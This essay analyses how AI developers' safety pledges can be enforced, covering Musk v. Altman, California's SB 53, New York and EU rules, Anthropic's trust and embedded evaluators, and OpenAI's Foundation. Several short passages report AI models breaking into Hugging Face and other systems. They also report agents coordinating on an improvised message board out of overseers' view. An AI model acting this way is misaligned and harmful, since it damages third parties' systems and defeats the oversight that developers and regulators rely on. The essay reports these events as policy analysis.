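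The evidence came mostly from founding documents and emails. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the exchanges in a January 2026 order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. In September 2017 Musk told his colleagues he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Sam Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, gave similar assurances. But in November Brockman wrote in his private files that he did not want to say they were committed, and that if they became a "b-corp" (a type of for-profit company) three months later, "then it was a lie".

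Brockman's notes mattered because making a promise without intending to keep it can be fraud in California. A company that makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind has not committed this kind of fraud. The law therefore distinguishes between sincere and insincere companies, which look the same when they sign a pledge, but a claimant needs evidence of what the company intended at the time. Musk got the notes only because the lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over documents.

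No court decided what the notes proved. Reuters reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, saying this would streamline the case. He had already dropped a claim for breach of an implied contract in October 2025, after the judge ordered him to narrow his case. The two claims against OpenAI that went to trial were for breach of a charitable trust and for *unjust enrichment*, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI breach its duties.

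The main rulings dealt with different questions:

| Date | Question | Ruling | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Had Musk probably created a charitable trust? | A "toss-up", so no order to stop OpenAI's restructuring | Whether a promise existed |
| January 2026 | Can a donor sue to enforce such a trust? | Yes | Standing |
| January 2026 | Did Musk lose that right by giving through intermediaries? | No | Standing |
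| January 2026 | Had he attached specific terms to his gifts? | Left for trial | Whether a promise existed |
| May 2026 | Did he sue in time? | No | Timing |

OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that donors had no standing and that Musk had made general gifts, which create no trust. The judge disagreed on standing. Only California's attorney general could enforce charitable trusts until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court allowed others with a special interest to do so. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles, alleging that the university had not met the conditions of the gift. The judge treated Musk the same way, even though most of his money had passed through charitable funds that legally owned it before OpenAI did.

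This helps donors much more than it helps the public. The 1964 ruling was meant to protect charities from harassment by members of the public with no special interest. A person who never gave OpenAI money would still struggle to sue it for abandoning its mission.

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks, but the jury reached a verdict in less than two hours. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. They found that both claims were filed too late, and the claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. Fortune (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely".

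Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment, starting when he knew or should have known what had happened. He sued in August 2024. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent Musk draft terms for its for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and that it had announced the subsidiary in March 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. For example, he said OpenAI's announcements had not revealed that the nonprofit would receive no surplus until other investors had received more than $250 billion.

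William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, called the verdict "substantive", saying it found that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, stressed that there was no finding on whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Molo is right about the legal result. The jury decided that Musk sued too late, not whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken it. But time limits protect people who rely on existing arrangements, and OpenAI's investors and staff had spent years building a company on the assumption that its structure was lawful.

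Time limits for suing are a particular problem when a company weakens a promise in small steps. Someone who sues after the first step may be told that nothing serious has happened yet, but by the time the change is obvious, the deadline may have passed. Anthropic changed its safety policy eight times in less than three years, so anyone trying to enforce such a promise would need to decide early which change to challenge.

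Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, though the judge suggested he would struggle to win. By late November 2026 there were no reports of a ruling on an appeal. The next trial between the two sides, due in Texas in March 2027, concerns a separate claim that OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the chatbot market, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻.

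### What a court could order

Even someone who proves that a developer broke its promise may not get a useful remedy. Courts usually award damages, which are poorly suited to a missed safety measure. Suppose a developer skips a promised safeguard, adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, or about $1.50 each if spread over 330 million Americans. Courts also rarely compensate people for a risk that has not yet hurt them. If the disaster happens, the damages may be more than the company can pay.

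A share of future profit is at least a sum of money, but its value is uncertain until the profit arrives. In Musk's case, a refund of his donations would have been about $38 million, but his expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to them, roughly 3,500 times as much. The jury returned its verdict an hour into Wazzan's testimony, so the judge never had to choose between such figures.

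MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Musk promised to seek no award for himself, his company xAI or any fund he controlled. He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and end the company's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Such orders would have done more than damages to restore what was allegedly promised, but they would also have affected thousands of employees and investors who had made no such promise.

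Courts are wary of ordering a company to keep doing something complicated. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket in Sheffield had promised in its 35-year lease to stay open during normal shopping hours, but it closed in 1995 because it was losing money. Britain's highest court refused to order it to reopen, so the landlord could only get damages. The judges did not want to supervise an unwilling business for years, when any dispute could lead to punishment for contempt of court.

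Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main judgment, explained that judges are more willing to order a company to achieve a definite result, because they can check whether the finished work complies. A promise to publish an outside audit by 30 June is therefore much easier to enforce than a promise to run a good safety programme, which is like the promise to run a supermarket. It is easier still for a court to forbid something, such as releasing a model before the audit is published.

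An order of this kind is useful only if it comes before the release. US courts can grant a *preliminary injunction*, an order that applies while a case continues, but the claimant normally has to show that they will probably win. Musk was refused one in March 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the judge said the balance of fairness would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs" if there was a trust, but it was too unclear whether there was one. A claimant trying to enforce a vaguely worded safety promise could therefore lose in practice, because the developer might have released the model a year before a trial settled what the promise meant.

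### Writing a pledge that a court can enforce

A trustee contract could avoid many of these problems. Suppose a developer wants to make a binding promise that outsiders will audit its security every year. Its lawyers could write the following into the contract:

- The trustee signs the contract and pays $1. This provides consideration and gives the trustee a clear right to sue, which the residents of East Los Angeles lacked.
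- The developer must publish an audit by 30 June each year, covering listed systems and carried out by a firm from an agreed list. As with ARM's staff numbers, outsiders can check this without asking what the developer believed.
- The contract lists every excuse for delay, such as the auditor going out of business, and leaves out general phrases like "if circumstances change".
- The developer cannot amend or end the contract without the trustee's written consent. Pacific Bell's managers had no such protection.
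- Each missed audit counts as a new breach, and a senior executive must tell the trustee in writing every year whether the company has complied. The trustee then knows when the time limit for suing starts.
- While an audit is overdue, the developer may not release a new model.

The contract also needs an end date. SoftBank's five-year pledge lasted long enough for ARM to hire people but did not protect their jobs afterwards. An AI developer might reasonably refuse to be bound forever by a 2026 list of systems, so the contract could run for three years and then continue until the trustee accepted a replacement.

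These terms are demanding but not unusual in business. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft specify payments, exclusive rights and expiry dates because each company wanted to be able to enforce them.

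## Laws that hold developers to their published policies

A contract with a trustee binds only the developers that choose to sign one, but a legislature can require every large developer to publish a safety policy and follow it. California did this in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general brings any case for a violation, so nobody has to show consideration, reliance or a personal stake in the promise.

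The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. The topics include how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company decides what to promise about each topic.

Suppose a developer writes that outside experts will test every new model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. Releasing a model without this testing would then break the law. If the developer had written only that it would "consider" outside testing, the same release would probably be legal.

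According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), legislators left so much open because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The law therefore relies on them to design their own precautions and gives officials power to check their claims. The disclosures should also provide evidence for better rules later.

### California, New York and the European Union

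New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same design. The European Union's AI Act combines this design with duties that companies do not write.

| | California: SB 53, as enacted | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
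| Must a developer follow its own text? | Yes | Yes, as in California | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| How it may change the text | Freely, but it must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | As in California | Freely, but it must log its reasons and give the regulator the new text within five business days |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
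| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

New York's law was much tougher when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly outside audit, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and the audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*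 (2026) describes the remaining framework requirements as copied from California's. Unlike California, though, New York lets its regulator write further rules.

Illinois brought back the audit requirement in a law signed in July 2026. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

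The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Signing the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to write and implement a safety framework, and to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they set in advance. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the Act. A developer whose framework commits it to very little therefore faces more legal risk in Europe than in California, because the Commission can find that following the framework was not enough to comply with the Act.

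All of these laws let a developer weaken its framework without an outsider's consent. In California, the public may not learn of a change until after it has been made. A company could loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model under the looser rule on 2 June, and not publish the new wording until 1 July. The attorney general might argue that the previously published text still applied on 2 June, but the statute does not settle this.

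Federal law could also override the state laws. The White House has urged Congress to do this, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes two other attempts, a proposed clause in the annual defence bill and an inquiry by the federal communications regulator. Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November. If a federal law overrode SB 53 without replacing its requirements, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again.

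### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

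OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified this in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts to judge that the model lacked it.

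Nathan Calvin, whose organisation, Encode, helped sponsor SB 53, considered the wording unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had announced no action on the allegation.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer can write an unclear sentence and later argue for whichever reading it prefers. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending the sentence before the release.

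The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a different gap, in incident reporting. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's (2026) *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August, with the legislative session nearly over, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

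Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack that month and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Even if SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, Bonta could ask whether the company had followed its own framework when it used its models internally, or whether it had broken another law.

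Europe has had similar trouble with reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the Act covers may partly explain this.

Officials also have trouble finding breaches. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the "High" rating and a description of its safeguards. Outsiders would find it much harder to spot a missing lock on a server. SB 53 protects safety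 staff who report violations, but legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed.

### What a breach costs

Legislators also cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The smallest company the law covers, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in that amount about every 20 minutes.

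Suppose a developer could release a model two weeks early by skipping a safeguard in its framework. If the model would earn $1 billion a month in profit, and profit lost to waiting is never recovered, the early release is worth about $460 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation, the fine would be about 0.2% of that gain.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not define. If each day of the two weeks were a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $14 million, still only 3% of the gain.

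European fines are large enough to affect the decision. OpenAI's revenue in that quarter was equivalent to $26.8 billion a year, so a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $800 million. That would outweigh the $460 million gain if the chance of being fined were above roughly 57%. Even a certain fine would not outweigh the $1 billion gain from releasing the model a month early.

A company that breaks SB 53 risks more than a fine. An investigation can force it to hand over internal documents, and a judgment that it broke its own safety rules would worry customers more than a watchdog's accusation. Delaware law also forbids directors from knowingly having their company break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, SB 53 adds very little to the expected penalty, pF, but it may increase the damage a breach does to the company's reputation.

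### Why liability can make a policy thinner

A company can also avoid liability by promising less. If developer A promises ten safeguards and puts nine in place, while developer B promises three and puts all three in place, only A has broken the law, even though it has three times as many safeguards as B.

The risk of honest mistakes gives developers another reason to publish fewer specific promises. SB 53 excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, where good faith could affect only the size of the fine. If each promise has an independent 5% chance of an accidental breach in a given year, a developer with ten promises has about a 40% chance of at least one breach, and a developer with three has about a 14% chance. A careful lawyer would probably advise the developer with ten to move seven of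 them into an internal manual. The developer might still keep all ten, but outsiders could no longer hold it to those seven.

Liability may also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. If a legally binding framework set that deadline today, the same admission would give the attorney general evidence of a violation. A legislature could reduce this problem by reducing or waiving fines for minor breaches that a company reports promptly.

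SB 53 puts some limits on thin policies. A framework must address all ten topics, and a developer can't lawfully claim safeguards it doesn't have. Customers and recruits can also compare frameworks. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as basically "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it as needed.

### Anthropic's two documents

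Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It did so in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Because the documents are separate, Anthropic can change the RSP or fall short of it without necessarily breaching the one it has designated as legally binding.

A company might use two documents so that it can make ambitious promises without being liable for them, but there is also an innocent explanation. A document that has to satisfy officials in several places needs settled definitions and an answer on every required topic, while the RSP contains recommendations for the whole industry and goals that Anthropic may not reach. If those goals were in a binding document, Anthropic could be fined for missing them and might well delete them. Having two documents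 lets it keep the goals public.

Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but the timing doesn't settle whether SB 53 influenced that decision. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since well before California passed the law, for reasons that would have applied without it.

A better test is which promises appear only in the voluntary document. Leaving a research goal that may fail out of the legally enforceable document is easy to defend. It would be more suspicious to leave out a safeguard that Anthropic already has and has promised to keep whatever its rivals do, such as its ASL-3 protections, because the company could accept liability for that safeguard at little risk.

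The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it seems. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that the RSP fits this definition too. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies whatever document they appear in. No court has ruled on either point.

OpenAI's experience gives other developers a reason to copy Anthropic. The Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had written as a voluntary policy before SB 53 existed. A shorter document, written by lawyers to comply with the law, would have given the group less to base an accusation on.

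### Duties that developers do not write themselves

A legislature can avoid weak promises by writing the duties itself. If every developer must pass the same outside test before release, none gains by promising less, and a careful company doesn't have to worry that a rival will skip the test.

Dario Amodei has moved towards this approach, writing in a June 2026 essay that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

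In November Amodei set out what he called an early outline of legislation, with five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models. SB 53 already covers part of this.
- They would face testing and auditing. Illinois will require audits of compliance, but no American state requires a model to pass a test.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, which none of the state laws requires.
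- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would also pace the frontier of AI development more generally.

The last two go furthest beyond the state laws because they would restrict how fast a company could move even if it followed its own framework perfectly. For example, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more powerful models. Officials could check whether a company had waited that long, but they would still have to decide which models were powerful enough to require it.

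Fixed duties also have problems. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and a legislature may take years to replace a bad one. An agency could update the tests faster, but it would need experts whom AI companies can pay far more than it can. A vaguer duty, such as New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk, would stay useful longer but leave developers unsure what a court would allow. Companies may also treat a legal minimum as all they need to do.

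Another objection concerns who is proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which discusses Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

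A speed limit could favour Anthropic or not, depending on its wording. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival. If every large new model has to wait 90 days, both companies wait and Anthropic keeps its lead. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, the rival can nearly catch up while Anthropic waits. An independent legislature would want to choose between these versions itself, since the choice could be worth billions of dollars to the company proposing the rule.

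A law could also combine the two approaches by setting a few duties that are easy to check and unlikely to become outdated, such as outside testing before release and a minimum level of security, and holding developers to their own published policies for the rest. The EU's rules come closest to this combination. To limit thinning of these policies, the law could require a developer's binding framework to include every safeguard the developer tells customers or officials it already has. Developers could keep future goals in a separate voluntary document, where missing one would not be illegal.

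## Giving up control or assets in advance

Laws, contracts and published policies leave a developer in charge of its models and are meant to influence what it does later. A developer can instead hand something over now, such as the right to make certain decisions, or shares that may become very valuable. If it later regrets this, that matters less because someone else already holds what it gave up. How well this works depends on who holds it and whether the developer can take it back.

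### Control that moves when things go badly

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton worked out when control of a business should change hands. In their model, an entrepreneur with no money needs an investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also enjoys running the business. They can't list in advance what the business should do in every situation, but they can agree on who will decide, and they can make that depend on a verifiable signal, such as a missed profit target.

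Suppose the investor puts in $70 million and receives all the money the business makes. Good and bad times are equally likely. The figures are invented for illustration and are in millions of dollars.

| | Money if the business continues | Value to the entrepreneur of continuing | Money if they sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Bad times | 20 | 40 | 70 |

Continuing is better overall in good times ($120 million against $90 million), and selling is better in bad times ($70 million against $60 million). If the investor were always in charge, they would sell even in good times, and the entrepreneur would have no money to pay them not to. If the entrepreneur were always in charge, the investor would have to pay at least $40 million to get a sale in bad times. That would leave the investor with at most $55 million on average, so they would refuse to fund the business.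 If control passes to the investor only in bad times, the investor makes $75 million on average and the business gets the better decision each time.

Ordinary debt works this way, since a borrower runs its own business until it misses a payment. But the signal has to reliably reflect the health of the business, because the investor will sell even a healthy business that misses its target through bad luck.

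An AI developer could similarly agree that if it failed an outside security audit, an independent body would decide on its releases until it passed. Nobody at the company would then have to choose to pause. But the investor in Aghion and Bolton's model has money at stake, and therefore a strong reason to use control once it has it, while a body acting for the public gains little by confronting management. The commitment's credibility therefore depends partly on who can remove that body, what information it can see, and whether it has ever overruled the company.

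Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that transfers control when a test shows danger. Anthropic comes closest by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk rivals pose regardless of what Anthropic does. But Anthropic's staff write the report, so they can influence whether the rule applies.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

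Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the October filing for its stock market listing, describes two special shares. The trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Neither share entitles its holder to any profits.

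Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little power to push the company to release models faster, but its founders have a great deal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. That share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This shift in control depends on founders leaving, regardless of how dangerous the models are.

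The trustees are fairly well protected from management. They hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026). They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But the founders helped select the first trustees, which *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents as a possible weakness.

Management also has some influence over the directors the trust elects. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's, says that one of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust chooses someone for this seat, or removes that director without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. If the trust can't rely on the designated director, it is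 left with three directors, the same number as the founders elect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

One of the seats the trust controls became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty when Anthropic filed in October, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. According to loops, the charter in force earlier that month let the chief executive break a tie.

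Changing the trust itself would be harder. Its power has no expiry date, but Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Stokel-Walker reports that since the 2026 filing, changes to the overall structure need substantial agreement from several parties. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards such a vote, they could block a change to the trust but not make one alone. In early October the trust agreement was still not public, so outsiders could not check how large a majority it required.

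The trust receives a lot of information, but often late. It gets each Risk Report, along with criticism from staff, only after management has approved the report. In April 2026, Anthropic became required to brief the trust regularly, and the trust gained its powers over outside reviews. It can request both public and private reviews. It also gets advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

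No public report describes the trust removing a director or overruling management. The trustees may have been satisfied, or may have got their way in private, but the public record would look the same if the trust were too weak to resist. The trust also has no direct power to stop a release. It would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that release decisions go to the board.

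### OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, including any replacements, and it can also remove directors. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If votes match shareholdings and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to be in favor.

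A bigger weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors have no seat on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first such director. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

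The Foundation's stake and warrant also give it a financial reason to want rapid growth, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation's incentive could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases.

State officials can go to court to enforce OpenAI's arrangement, a protection that Anthropic's lacks. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or to weaken its own right to appoint directors. It must also give notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. But the memorandum gives California no stated veto over these changes,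 so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a judge.

The Foundation has a formal right to see almost anything at the company. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as the board. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the warning signs beforehand, such as the messages OpenAI's agents had been exchanging on an improvised message board since May.

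However, the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not said when or why the delays happened, and they may have lasted months or only a few days.

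OpenAI's earlier board had used a much stronger power in 2023, when it briefly removed Sam Altman. Most of the directors responsible then left. An independent review attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not a safety dispute. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out when staff and investors opposed the decision. A guardian may therefore achieve more with a modest power it can use often, such as delaying a release, than with one so drastic that using it threatens the company.

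### Shares given and shares promised

Giving away property can be simpler than giving away control, because the recipient doesn't have to confront anyone to benefit. The OpenAI Foundation already owns shares in OpenAI, so if they rise in value, it becomes richer without anyone at the company having to keep a promise.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have only pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, each stake would be worth roughly $21 billion, of which about $17 billion is pledged, for a total of around $120 billion across all seven founders. A higher share price would make the pledge more valuable to others but also more expensive to keep. If the price tripled, each founder would have to give away about $51 billion.

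Because of the special founders' share, a founder could give away nearly all their ordinary shares and still help control the 50.1% vote. This removes one reason to break the pledge, but it also means the gifts would not limit the founders' power over the company's models.

A founder could make the pledge much more credible by transferring shares now to a charity or a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets the donor recommend grants. Under American law, the charity would own the shares and the founder could not take them back, whereas a charity would find it hard to enforce a pledge that names no recipient. But the donor could still recommend where the money goes, and the law sets no general deadline for spending it, so the public might wait decades to benefit.

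Anthropic itself has put about 5% of the company, worth roughly $75 billion at the same valuation, into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. The transfer is stronger evidence of commitment than a pledge of the same size, but its value to the public depends on who controls the fund and whether the company could change the fund's purpose.

### Evaluators inside the company

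A developer can also hand over access in advance. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed its Risk Reports. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and they have company equipment and a place to work.

The argument for embedding outside evaluators within a developer is that many dangers arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports the argument. According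 to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of the company's research pace left readers to take much of the reasoning on trust.

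Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and lists other tests of independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, noting that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. A different concern is that Accenture could lose a lot by falling out with a leading developer. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI.

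Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Amodei describes the commitment as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise it over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the access when it became inconvenient. It could not take back what the evaluators had already learned, though confidentiality rules might stop them from publishing all of it. Outsiders would also notice if the evaluators suddenly left. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by agreeing to a fixed term that only the trust could end early. The evaluators would also need the right to say publicly why they had left.

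### Money that a breach would forfeit

A developer could also put money in *escrow*, meaning that a neutral third party holds it until certain conditions are met. The third party would return the money if the developer kept its promise and give it to someone else if the developer broke it. Builders often post similar bonds, but no leading AI developer has announced one for a safety promise.

In the earlier example, a delay would cost a developer $40 billion, and refusing to delay would lose it trust worth $30 billion. A $10 billion deposit would be just enough to make up the difference if the judge never made a mistake. But if the judge detects 80% of real breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 5% of cases where the developer complied, breaking the promise raises the chance of losing the deposit by 75 percentage points, so the deposit has to be at least $13.3 billion.

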